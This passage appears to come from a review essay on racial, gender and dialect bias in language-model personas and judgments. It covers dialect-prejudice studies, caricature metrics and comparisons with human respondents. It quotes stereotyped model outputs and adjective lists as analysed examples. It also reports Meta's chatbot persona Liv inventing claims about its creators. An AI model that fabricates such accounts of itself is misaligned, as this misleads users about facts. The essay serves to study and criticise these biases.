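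Some model output looks similar on the page. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) had models rewrite standard English sentences in African American Language. GPT-3 turned "for that new money" into "fo' dat new money" and "desperate" into "'esperate". GPT-4 left the first phrase unchanged but changed the grammar elsewhere in the sentence.

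The respelling may therefore have been a habit of older models, but the content has remained stereotyped. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that generated texts in the dialect contained stereotypes about how African Americans grow up and had a more positive tone than texts by real speakers. The models also underused the dialect's grammatical features. Minstrelsy likewise combined stock content with poor imitation, although its tone was mocking. The similarities in spelling and content are only a reason to test the resemblance properly by comparing model output with surviving minstrel scripts.

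*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) describes a ChatGPT extension that promises "Gen Z slang" and frequently produces African American English under that label, which hides where the expressions came from. But the paper also warns that restricting a model to standard English would push the dialect out of yet another part of public life and reinforce the idea that only one way of speaking is correct.

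The question of who gets to perform a Black identity became news in January 2025, when people noticed AI characters that Meta had put on its social networks in 2023. One of them, Liv, presented itself as a "Black queer momma", according to Fortune (2025). When the *Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv about its origins, it answered that its creators included ten white men and one white woman. It also said that they had "admitted they lacked diverse references", as Axios reported in *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025).

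A chatbot can invent a plausible history for itself, so these answers are not evidence about Meta's staff. Meta removed the accounts, saying it was fixing a bug that had kept users from blocking them. The case still shows that a large company considered such a character suitable for the public. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson place identity-prompted text in a longer history of outsiders speaking for marginalized people, and Liv fits that history regardless of who wrote its profile.

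### Why praise can harm

Most of the portrayals that Cheng and colleagues collected are compliments, but positive stereotypes can also do harm. Cheng and colleagues cite two examples from a 2015 review of research on positive stereotypes by the psychologist Alexander Czopp and colleagues. Discrimination at work can take the form of an inappropriate compliment. Equal opportunity programs have also overlooked some ethnic groups, which can easily happen when people assume a group is already doing well.

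Models can also pair a positive stereotype with a negative one. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models short biographies that differed only in the person's first name and asked yes-or-no questions about the person. Compared with white names, Asian names made 17 of the models more likely to call the person intelligent, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. But they made 18 models less likely to call the person confident and 17 less likely to call the person a leader. Törnberg compares this to the "bamboo ceiling", the barrier that keeps Asian Americans out of senior positions even when others regard them as highly competent.

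These differences are small, and most are not statistically significant for any single model. Chance is unlikely to explain the agreement among so many models, though they probably learned from much of the same text, so the 19 results aren't independent. The result matters more for large collections of judgments than for any one person. It also shows that a model can rate someone as brilliant and still pass them over, so an average of favorable and unfavorable words can be misleading.

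Praise can also limit what people expect someone to do by directing them toward one kind of work. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied how models match occupations to people based on their dialect. The models linked African American English to jobs such as singer, musician and comedian, and linked it least to psychologist, professor and economist. The belief that Black people are musical sounds generous, but it is harmful if it affects who gets an interview for a university post.

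Describing people as resilient does harm in a different way, because it praises them for surviving something nobody should have to survive. A reader who admires the survivor may not ask about the cause. The stories about Maria and Jamal encourage the same response. Maria succeeds because John is patient, and Jamal's family eats because Sara cares about her work. Shieh and colleagues object that these stories treat the characters' difficulties as personal and leave out the institutions that contribute to them.

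Favorable descriptions are not always harmful. An Asian woman may accurately describe herself as petite, and a Black woman may say she is proud of her resilience. Research on positive stereotypes gives reason to worry when nearly every member of a group receives the same compliment. But most of that research studied how people treat each other, so the size of the effect is uncertain when a model writes the compliment.

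### Models beside surveys from 1933 to 2012

In 1933 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly published a survey in which Princeton students chose from a list the adjectives they thought best described various ethnic groups. Other researchers repeated the exercise and published results in 1951, 1969 and 2012. Together these surveys show what Americans, or at least American students, were willing to say about African Americans at different times.

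In a paper published in *Nature* later in 2024, Hofmann and colleagues used this record to identify the period that models' associations most resemble. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They put a tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and treated the model's next word as the judgment. For a tweet t and an adjective x, they calculated p(x | t), the probability that x follows the prompt containing t.

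The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to words such as "lazy" after tweets in African American English and in standard American English. In 2,019 pairs, both versions had the same meaning. One began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart used "I am" instead of "I be". If the probability of "lazy" were 0.02 after the first version and 0.01 after the second, the model would associate laziness with the dialect. These prompts never mentioned race. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models directly about African Americans.

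| Source of the judgment | Five strongest adjectives |
|---|---|
| People surveyed, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People surveyed, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, given the dialect | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, given the dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| GPT-4, asked about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

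Hofmann and colleagues had each model rank all the adjectives, then measured how high it ranked the ones people had chosen in each survey. For judgments based on dialect, agreement was highest with the 1933 survey, fell with each later one, and was close to chance for 2012. The models' top adjectives were also more negative than those in any of the surveys.

The difference affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against any departure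 from standard English could adequately explain the results.

The match with 1933 is less obvious for GPT-4, the newest model tested. Its five strongest adjectives include only one from the 1933 list, "ignorant", but two from the 2012 list, "loud" and "aggressive". The claim that its associations predate the civil rights movement depends on the full ranking, which is better evidence than five words but harder to check by eye. The models chose only among adjectives from the surveys, so the test couldn't detect associations that the surveys had left out.

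The pattern reversed when the researchers named the group. The models' adjectives were then closest to the 2012 survey and least like the 1933 one, and they rarely agreed with any survey more than chance would predict. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all five top adjectives were favorable. This is the study's most important result for identity prompts, which also name the group. The study gives no reason to expect insults from the 1930s in the resulting text, but it does suggest that cheerful personas are poor evidence that a model has no hostile associations.

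Training may have widened this gap. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favorability of the adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from −0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5. The average for speakers of the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03.

### Later tests of the dialect result

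In early 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Besides the biographies, he gave them 35 pairs of short texts with the same content in the two dialects. All 19 were less likely to label the African American English version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points, and less likely to attribute it to an educated writer, by 69 points. They were also 31 points less likely to rate the writer as worth hiring.

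Formality can't explain why 16 models also judged the writers less intelligent, though it might explain the answers about professional tone, since few people write business letters in any dialect. By contrast, every model rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected bias based on names, which auditors look for most often, and left the rest.

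Other recent work supports the main point. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained simple classifiers to read judgments of warmth and competence from the internal activations of three small open models. The classifiers scored texts in African American English as less competent and slightly less warm than versions of the same texts in standard English. When users asked the models what impression they had of them, the models tended to call the users warm and competent whatever they had written, so these answers would have been unreliable evidence of the models' internal judgments.

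These studies confirm that models still judge speakers of the dialect harshly, but they don't repeat the comparison with each survey. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) comes closer, finding patterns consistent with the Princeton surveys. Contrary to earlier work, it also found that the bias grew when the prompt named the dialect. This doesn't contradict what Hofmann and colleagues found when they asked about African Americans, because the 2026 prompts named a way of speaking and deliberately avoided naming a race. But it does mean that explicit labels don't reliably bring out a model's more polite associations.

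### A century of printed English

In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) studied what people printed rather than what they would tell a researcher in a survey. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The researchers used a separate embedding for each decade of the twentieth century, trained on books and other American texts.

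To find the adjectives most associated with women in a decade, researchers averaged the vectors for words such as "she" and "her", did the same for men, and measured how far each adjective was from the two averages. An adjective closer to the average for women counts as associated with women. When they repeated the calculation for occupations, the results tracked the share of women in those jobs in census data, which gives some confidence that the distances reflect society rather than an accident of the method.

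"Delicate" ranked third on the list for women in 1910 and first in 1950, but had dropped out of the top ten by 1990. It was distinctive of women again in the GPT-4 personas of 2023. For this word, at least, the personas resemble older print more than recent print. However, Garg and colleagues warn against relying on any single word's rank because embeddings are noisy.

The quiet, graceful Asian women in the GPT-4 personas are fairly close to the stereotypes of 1990 but have little in common with those of 1910. In 1910 the adjectives most closely associated with common Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". Much of the change came after 1965, when a new law allowed far more immigration from Asia. The comparison with the personas is rough, because the surnames were mostly Chinese and the calculation didn't separate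 women from men.

Garg and colleagues also trained embeddings on the *New York Times* from 1988 to 2005. Throughout the period, words for Islam were closer to words about terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the gap grew after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This pattern fits the media portrayals Shaheen criticized better than it fits the pious but peaceful personas. The study couldn't include Black Americans because their surnames are too similar to those of white Americans to distinguish the two groups.

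### Whether analysts read history into harmless words

"Petite", "family" and "religious" are ordinary words that many people would gladly apply to themselves. Someone who knows the history of a stereotype can probably find a trace of it in almost any description of the group, so it is fair to ask whether the text reflects that history or the analyst is reading it in.

Cheng and colleagues' own reading partly supports this objection. They treat "blue", "blonde" and "pale" as fairly objective descriptions of white people, unlike the words for other groups, but they note that white supremacists have idealized the same features. If even the neutral words have an ugly history, such a history can't be what separates harmful descriptions from harmless ones.

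The best argument for a link to past discrimination rests on which words occur together and for which groups, so it doesn't require "petite" to be offensive in itself. The models could have described Asian women in many equally true ways, but they repeatedly used words suggesting smallness, smoothness and delicacy, and used them much less for the default groups. A long tradition of similar images explains this pattern better than chance does. Nobody has to have intended it, since a model can reproduce a pattern from its training text without any record of its origin.

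Analysts could do more to rule out the influence of their own expectations. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, two of the authors labeled the stereotypes in a sample of stories and checked how often they agreed. Agreement shows that two people can apply a label such as "perpetual foreigner" consistently, but both knew the study's purpose. A stricter test would remove the names and group labels, mix in stories about white characters, and ask readers with no stake in the result to identify the stereotypes.

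Counting the roles that characters play avoids much of the difficulty of linking portrayals to past discrimination. A reader can see whether Maria is the tutor or the student who needs one without knowing any history, and a reader who rejected every claim about white saviors would still have to explain the 13,580 stories in which she struggles. There is no comparable evidence for a word like "vibrant", where the case for a historical link depends almost entirely on how well the reader knows the tradition.

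## When identity displaces the topic of the answer

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write online comments about computers and electronics. The comments were about that topic when the prompt described the writer only as "a person", but mostly about identity when it described the writer as a nonbinary person.

The same thing happened with other everyday topics. In comments on how to read guitar music, one nonbinary persona called learning the guitar empowering because it went beyond the limits of gender, and another advised readers to embrace their unique perspective. Neither discussed reading music. The man who commented on the same topic recommended a guide with clear steps and pictures, and in a comment on cars he praised the smooth drive of his Ford Mustang.

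The guitar comments give too much space to identity and too little to the topic, as did the answer about immigration that dwelt on eyesight. No single word in the comments is offensive, and readers can see the problem without knowing any history.

### Why difference is not enough

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang call such answers caricatures. They take the idea from David Perkins, who in 1975 defined a caricature as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms." A cartoonist who draws a politician with a big nose starts from a nose that really is larger than most, then enlarges it. Keeping to features that distinguish the subject from other people is individuation, and enlarging them is exaggeration. A drawing that distorts the face at random isn't a caricature, because nobody could tell who it was.

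In model text, a caricature is an answer that both exaggerates what distinguishes the persona and does so at the expense of the topic. A conservative and a liberal who comment on taxes ought to sound different, and a simulation that made them sound the same would be useless. Recognizable features are a fault only when the persona would have shown them whatever the topic was.

### From two defaults to a score

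CoMPosT is named for the four things that define a simulation: its context, model, persona and topic. To score a simulation, the researchers keep the context and model fixed and generate three sets of 100 texts. The first set is the simulation itself, such as a nonbinary person's comments on how to dress for a funeral. The second, the default-persona simulation, keeps the topic but attributes the comments to "a person". The third, the default-topic simulation, keeps the nonbinary person but leaves out the topic, so the prompt is only for a comment posted to an online forum.

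The procedure tests individuation first. A language model trained for the purpose turns each comment into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. A classifier then learns from 80% of the comments to separate the simulation from the default persona, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% is the individuation score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, which means the persona has made no detectable difference. The comments then can't be caricatures, and the procedure stops.

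Otherwise, the researchers measure exaggeration along a line between the persona and the topic. They use the log-odds method from *Marked Personas* to find the words that distinguish the default-topic comments from the default-persona comments. For the funeral example, "gender", "nonbinary" and "identity" mark the persona's end of the line, and "funeral", "dress" and "deceased" mark the topic's end. Each word's vector is the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. If p₁ … pₖ are the vectors of the persona words and t₁ … tₘ those of the topic words, the line, or semantic axis, is:

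V = (p₁ + … + pₖ)/k − (t₁ + … + tₘ)/m

The next step is to compare each comment with V by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Let s be the average cosine for the simulation, a the average for the default persona and b the average for the default topic. Then:

exaggeration = (s − a) / (b − a)

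In an invented example, the simulation has an average cosine of 0.30, the default persona 0.10 and the default topic 0.50. The score is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10), or 0.5. On this axis, the simulated comments are halfway between what "a person" writes about the topic and what the persona writes without a topic.

The formula can produce scores outside the 0 to 1 range that Cheng, Piccardi and Yang describe. If the simulation's cosine in this example were 0.05, the score would be −0.125, because the comments would be even more topical than the default. The paper also sets no threshold above which a text counts as a caricature, so the score is better for ranking personas and topics than for judging any one of them.

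### Results for GPT-4 in 2023

The researchers tested 15 personas: five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political positions, three ages and the plain "person". For the online forum, they took 15 broad categories from the how-to site WikiHow and 15 subjects from ProCon.org, a site about public controversies. Each had a general and a specific version, such as "abortion" and "should abortion be legal?" They also simulated interviews using 30 contentious questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answer options removed.

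The classifier could tell every persona from "a person" more often than chance. In the forum, men and women were the hardest to distinguish from "a person". In the interviews, average accuracy was above 0.95 for every persona, probably because the answers varied so little. Accuracy that high for every persona can't help to rank them, so the main findings rely on the measure of exaggeration.

In the forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average exaggeration scores. The interviews produced nearly the same list, with the 80-year-old persona in place of the Black one. The man and woman personas scored lowest. The Asian persona also scored fairly low, which surprised the researchers.

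Exaggeration was greater for general topics than for specific ones, and for uncontroversial topics than for controversial ones. Health had the highest average exaggeration, followed by philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. To test the effect of specificity, the researchers wrote health topics at five levels of detail, from the single word "health" to questions such as how far social media harms one's mental health. Exaggeration fell as the topics became more specific.

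This makes sense if a vague topic gives the model little to write about besides the persona. It also means that a test using one-word topics will find more caricature than a survey with precise questions. The interview scores were close to those for the specific forum topics. When the researchers moved the forum topics into the interview prompt and the Pew questions into the forum prompt, the patterns still depended on the topics, so the format wasn't the main cause.

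In a third setting, GPT-4 completed posts by Republican and Democratic Twitter users about public figures and social groups. Republican personas had higher exaggeration scores on average. Posts about groups, especially racial groups, scored higher than posts about individual politicians.

All these results describe one model from 2023. They rank the groups within its output and do not measure how much real members of those groups would bring up their identity.

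### How well the score measures caricature

To check the axes, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang removed each seed word in turn, rebuilt its end of the axis without it, and confirmed that the word was still closer to that end than to the other. They also read the word lists and found that a person could easily tell which list belonged to the persona and which to the topic. For individuation, they tried a second embedding model and a method that clusters texts without using labels, and the broad pattern held.

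These checks show that the axis separates two kinds of text, but not that it measures caricature. The first check is also easy to pass, because words from the same set of comments often occur in the same sentences and so have similar vectors. A more convincing validation would compare the scores with readers' ratings of how far each comment strays from its topic into identity.

The word lists themselves reveal a more serious problem. The table gives some of the words that defined each end of four axes.

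| Persona and topic | Words at the persona's end | Words at the topic's end |
|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary person, how to dress for a funeral | gender, nonbinary, identity, society | funeral, dress, colors, deceased |
| Black person, historic statue removal | black, race, racism, experiences | statues, history, past, removing |
| Woman, holidays and traditions | vacuum, cleaner, product, suction | traditions, holidays, celebrate, family |
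| Man, how to know if you love someone | laptop, battery, performance, purchased | love, happiness, truly, feelings |

When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no topic, it often reviewed vacuum cleaners. The woman's caricature score for holidays therefore reflects how much her comments on holidays resemble a vacuum cleaner review, and it is low because they hardly do. The researchers point out that the woman's comments contained this and other gender stereotypes despite her low score. The man's score has the same weakness, since his comments without a topic were about phones and laptops. A low score for men or women thus shows only that what the model wrote about them by default didn't carry over to other topics, not that GPT-4 portrayed them well.

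The man's axis could also produce unstable scores. If the topic were computers, his comments with and without a topic would both be about electronics, and the two defaults might have cosines as close as 0.10 and 0.12. A change of 0.01 in the simulation's cosine would then move the score by 0.5.

The opposite error occurs when identity bears on the topic. Suppose a Black commenter argues that a town should remove a statue of a slaveholder because it honors racism. The argument answers the question directly, but it raises the score because "racism" is among the words at the persona's end of the axis. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang accept that identity may properly influence an answer, but they still expect the answer to differ from what the persona writes when there is no topic. This standard is reasonable for a topic like guitar music but too strict for the statue, where a good answer may well include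 the same words about race. The high scores for Democratic personas' Twitter posts about race are hard to interpret for the same reason.

A comment can also score higher by saying less about the topic. The axis subtracts the topic words from the persona words, so a vague comment will usually fall between the two ends even if it never mentions identity. Reading a sample of the high-scoring texts would show whether they discuss identity or just say little about the topic. For the nonbinary persona, the comments on guitars and cars leave little doubt that identity displaced the topic.

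Finally, the score compares GPT-4's answers with its own answers as "a person", which are not neutral. Men are often the unnamed default, so they may have scored low partly because GPT-4's "person" already resembled a man. Human answers, such as the self-descriptions that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected, make a better baseline.

### Later uses of the measure

Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Shachi*, rebuilt the test as one of ten tasks for checking their simulation software. They used GPT-3.5 with 15 personas and 30 pairs of topics. Their scores differed from the originals by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.23 when they shuffled the answers.

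However, they sorted both sets of scores by size before comparing them, so the error would have been zero even if the nonbinary persona had scored 0.8 and the man 0.2 in one run, and the other way round in the next. The result shows that other researchers can reproduce the overall spread of scores, but it doesn't confirm which groups GPT-4 caricatured most.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) applied both measures to personas with a stated opinion. Some of these personas were incongruous, meaning that they held an opinion uncommon in their demographic group, as with a conservative who supports gun control. The classifier could still distinguish the incongruous personas' statements from the default, but these statements were less varied and exaggerated the group's features significantly less than those of personas with typical opinions. A lower exaggeration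 score can therefore come with a narrower range of answers, which also portrays the group badly.

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied exaggeration without this score. Models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families stood in for 1,186 real users of X, formerly Twitter, and replied to the same political posts. Only about 4% of the real replies contained a hashtag and 13% an emoji. Models that had seen a user's biography and 30 past posts used such markers far more often, and DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. The models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, which agrees with the higher scores for conservatives and Republicans in GPT-4's output. This is stronger evidence than the earlier scores because each simulated reply can be compared with a human reply to the same post.

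These studies use "caricature" to mean a fault in a persona's writing. The word has a second meaning in survey research. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses it to describe simulated populations in which demographics predict answers more strongly than they do among real people.

In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) examined what happens when exaggerated personas interact. They created 500 simulated users from answers to a 2020 American election survey and put them on a platform resembling Twitter. Each persona listed the user's party, vote, and the public figures and institutions the user loved or hated, and details such as age, job and hobbies. Almost no user followed anyone from the other party. Many more did when the researchers removed the lists and the party labels from the prompts, even though the personas still stated whether they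 were liberal or conservative. Most results come from GPT-4o-mini, but newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, gave consistent results.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a persona turns every survey answer into a standing instruction, whether or not the respondent cared about the question. To test whether other details would weaken the effect of politics, they told half the users that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. This didn't change how politically divided the users were. As political statements were removed, soccer divided the users more, but never as much as politics had. A statement seems to have more influence when the prompt contains fewer others, which may be why a prompt that gives only the writer's gender produces a comment about gender. Soccer's weaker effect suggests that some identities also have more influence than others, regardless of what else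 is in the prompt.

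## How model answers compare with what group members say

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson put the same questions to models and to real members of each group in their 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, which produced the answer about immigration and eyesight. They also asked people outside each group to answer as though they belonged to it, so that they could test whether an identity prompt makes a model sound like a member of the group or like an outsider imitating one.

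### Members, imitators and models

The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For each of 16 identities, 100 members answered for themselves and 100 other people imitated them. The identities included three races (Black, white and Asian), three genders (men, women and nonbinary people) and four combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. The rest were three generations and three disability categories (impaired vision, attention deficit disorder and no disability). Imitators could have a good deal in common with the group they imitated. Of the 100 people who imitated Black men, 9 were Black, though 83 were white and 60 were women.

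In July and August 2023, the researchers collected another 100 answers per identity from each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. The developer of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored had removed refusals and moralizing from its training examples, so its answers help test whether the results depend on training models to refuse or moralize.

One question was "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" Two more asked for opinions on political topics. The researchers chose these topics from a 2022 election survey because Americans' opinions on them were most closely related to their race, gender, age or disability. For people with impaired vision, for example, the topics were immigration and climate change. In the annotation tasks, people of different races judged whether three messages were offensive, and people of different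 genders rewrote gloomy messages in a positive way.

Before comparing the answers, the researchers deleted phrases such as "as a woman", so that the labels themselves couldn't create a difference.

### The test for out-group imitation

The main measure uses embeddings from a model called Sentence-BERT. For each of the 100 model answers, the researchers found the closest answer by a member of the group and the closest answer by an imitator. This gives two lists of 100 distances. Let m₁ be the average distance to the nearest member and s₁ its standard deviation, and let m₂ and s₂ be the same for imitators. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both lists are equally spread out, then gives:

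t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/100 + s₂²/100)

A positive t means the model's answers are closer to the imitations. If m₁ is 0.30, m₂ is 0.27 and both standard deviations are 0.08, t is about 2.7. This passes the usual threshold of about 1.97, even though the model's answers are only a tenth closer to the imitations than to the members' answers.

Using the nearest answer favors the model, because a model answer scores well if even one group member said something similar. A hundred nearly identical model answers could all score well by resembling the same person's answer. The researchers therefore added five other measures. One takes the average distance to all the human answers instead of the distance to the nearest. Two repeat these calculations with words and word pairs in place of embeddings, measuring the share that two texts do not have in common.

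The last two measures use 1-to-5 ratings of, for example, how hard an answer makes life in America seem. One compares the average ratings. The other, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the ratings in one set would have to move to match those in the other set.

### Which personas sounded like outsiders

Four models and six measures give 24 comparisons per identity for the question about belonging to the group, and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows how many of these comparisons had the models significantly closer to the imitators.

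| Persona | Life as a member of the group (of 24) | Political topics (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political topics, the models also sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like group members in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 of 48 for women. If the models had been equally close to both, about one comparison in 40 would have favored the outsiders by chance. But all six measures were applied to the same texts, so 23 results out of 24 amount to far fewer than 23 separate pieces of evidence.

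There was no such effect in the annotation tasks, where identity made little difference to what either people or models wrote.

Black personas are missing from the table, even though the test was best able to detect imitation for identities such as Black people and Black women, where members and imitators differed most clearly. Most measures didn't place those personas closer to the imitators. The test therefore doesn't show that the stock words Cheng and colleagues found in personas of Black women come from an outsider's point of view.

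For many other identities, the answers of members and imitators did not differ significantly. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson acknowledge that when the two sets of answers are similar, it may not mean much that a model's answers are closer to one of them.

Some of the imitators may also have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers to the question about belonging to a group and estimated how many a model had written. The estimate was 8 of 100 for people imitating women but none for women themselves, and 6 for people imitating nonbinary people but 2 for nonbinary people. For men the pattern was reversed, with 5 suspect answers from men and none from their imitators. The researchers kept these answers because they found no reliable way to filter them out. GPT-4's answer is likely to resemble another chatbot's, so even six such answers could shift the measures based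 on the nearest match, though they would hardly affect the averages.

Another possible explanation is that group members could draw on their own experiences. Many of the nonbinary participants wrote emotionally about their lives. Imitators and models had no such memories, so both probably wrote in more general terms. The models' answers would then be classed as out-group imitation even if they reflected none of the imitators' mistaken ideas. They would still be inadequate for a researcher who wanted testimony.

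Models may also write like outsiders about people in general. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) recounts a study of risky decisions that did not involve social identity. The models' choices were closer to what people expect others to do than to what individuals actually do. People tend to assume that others are more rational than they are themselves, and the models' choices fit that assumption.

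### Less variety than people

To test for flattening, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared the variety within each set of 100 answers. They used four measures:

- the average share of an answer's words and word pairs that fewer than 5% of the other answers contain
- the average cosine distance between pairs of answers
- the trace of the covariance matrix, which adds up how much the answers vary along each dimension of the embedding
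- how many of the five possible ratings appear at least once

All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly every measure and for almost all the identities. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five ratings across 100 answers. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored's answers were also less varied than people's, so refusals and moralizing can't fully explain the difference.

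Two of the four measures, the trace and the average cosine distance, are equal when embeddings have length 1, as those from many versions of Sentence-BERT do. People rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, so a person who feels strongly might choose a 5 where GPT-3.5 would choose a 4. The word counts use neither embeddings nor ratings, and they still generally show the same gap.

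The models' answers about being nonbinary left out details that human participants gave. The models often described the same difficulty, that other people ignore one's pronouns, and assumed that those pronouns were "they" and "them". One human participant, who identifies as transmasculine, uses both "he" and "they". Another wrote about who "qualifies" as nonbinary in other people's eyes.

Flattening affected white men too, but Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson consider it more harmful to groups long portrayed as one-dimensional. They connect it to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on intersectionality, which drew attention to how Black women's experiences are overlooked when people discuss women or Black people as a single group. A simulated sample of women that contains only the most likely answer would repeat that omission.

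### Which groups sound most alike

Psychologists have long known that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Later research found that members of dominant groups see outsiders as more uniform, but members of subordinate groups often see their own group as more uniform than the dominant one. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) looked for the same tendency in GPT-3.5 and called it homogeneity bias.

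They asked for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women, in 13 formats that ranged from biographies to horror stories. They collected 500 texts for each combination, 52,000 in all, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts written for the same prompt. One of the most similar pairs consists of two stories about an African American man that begin "In a world divided by prejudice" and end with him inspiring other people.

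Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about white Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans about 60% of the time. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more alike than texts about men, so a random pair about women would be more alike than a random pair about men about 51% of the time.

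The paper's tiny p-values add little evidence, because the 13 million pairs all come from the same 52,000 texts. The racial differences appeared with all seven ways of computing the embeddings, which is more reassuring. The effect of gender was less consistent, since it changed direction for white and Asian Americans depending on the method.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the minority texts were alike simply because so many were about hardship. They were about hardship more often, but they remained more uniform both among texts about hardship and among texts about other subjects. The focus on hardship therefore explains only part of the uniformity.

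Because the method has no human baseline, it can show that GPT-3.5 varied its texts about some groups less than others, but not whether the groups themselves are equally varied. The self-descriptions that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected help provide that comparison, because people's answers were about equally varied whatever their race.

In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) tested six newer models on stories about Black and white men and women. Five models portrayed Black people as more alike than white people, and five portrayed women as more alike than men. The small model Chocolatine-Fusion-14B showed the reverse for race, and a version of Phi-4 showed the reverse for gender. In all three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, texts about white men were the most varied, followed by those about Black men, white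 women and Black women. Gender therefore mattered more than race in these models, whereas race had mattered more in GPT-3.5.

The open models that Lutz and colleagues tested wrote less varied self-descriptions for Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas than for personas of other racial groups. Self-descriptions for male personas were among the most varied.

Some of the apparent bias may come from the embedding models rather than the models under test. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) avoided embeddings by asking GPT-4 for single words or short expressions. It measured the chance that two randomly chosen completions differ, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each distinct completion. If 60% of completions were "calm" and 40% "tense", the result would be 1 − (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.48. Across five studies, the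 bias changed so much with the situation and the wording of the prompt that the paper suggests earlier results may have reflected the embeddings.

Lee and Jeon's test can't settle this because it also used embeddings. The human answers that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected only partly help. An embedding model that treats all text about a race as similar would understate the variety in the models' answers more than in people's, because people mentioned their race less. The evidence that models vary less than people is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of which groups they portray most uniformly.

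### The history of speaking for others

A model answer that sounds like an outsider's is not necessarily harmful. The study found this pattern most consistently when models answered as white people describing what it is like to be white, and few would argue that this silences white Americans. The argument for harm depends on the history of outsiders speaking for a group.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson take many of their examples from disability. Researchers have sometimes blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind people. Someone who has just put on a blindfold hasn't learned to live without sight, so the simulation gives a false impression of what blind people can do and need. Caretakers and relatives have also spoken for autistic people. They may advocate medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma goes unheard. In both cases,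 the people who made the substitution thought it was helpful.

In her 1991 essay "The Problem of Speaking for Others", the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how true they are. She warned that a privileged person who speaks for a less privileged one can erase that person's voice and reinforce the hierarchy between them. But she did not conclude that people should speak only for themselves, since silence can also leave an injustice in place.

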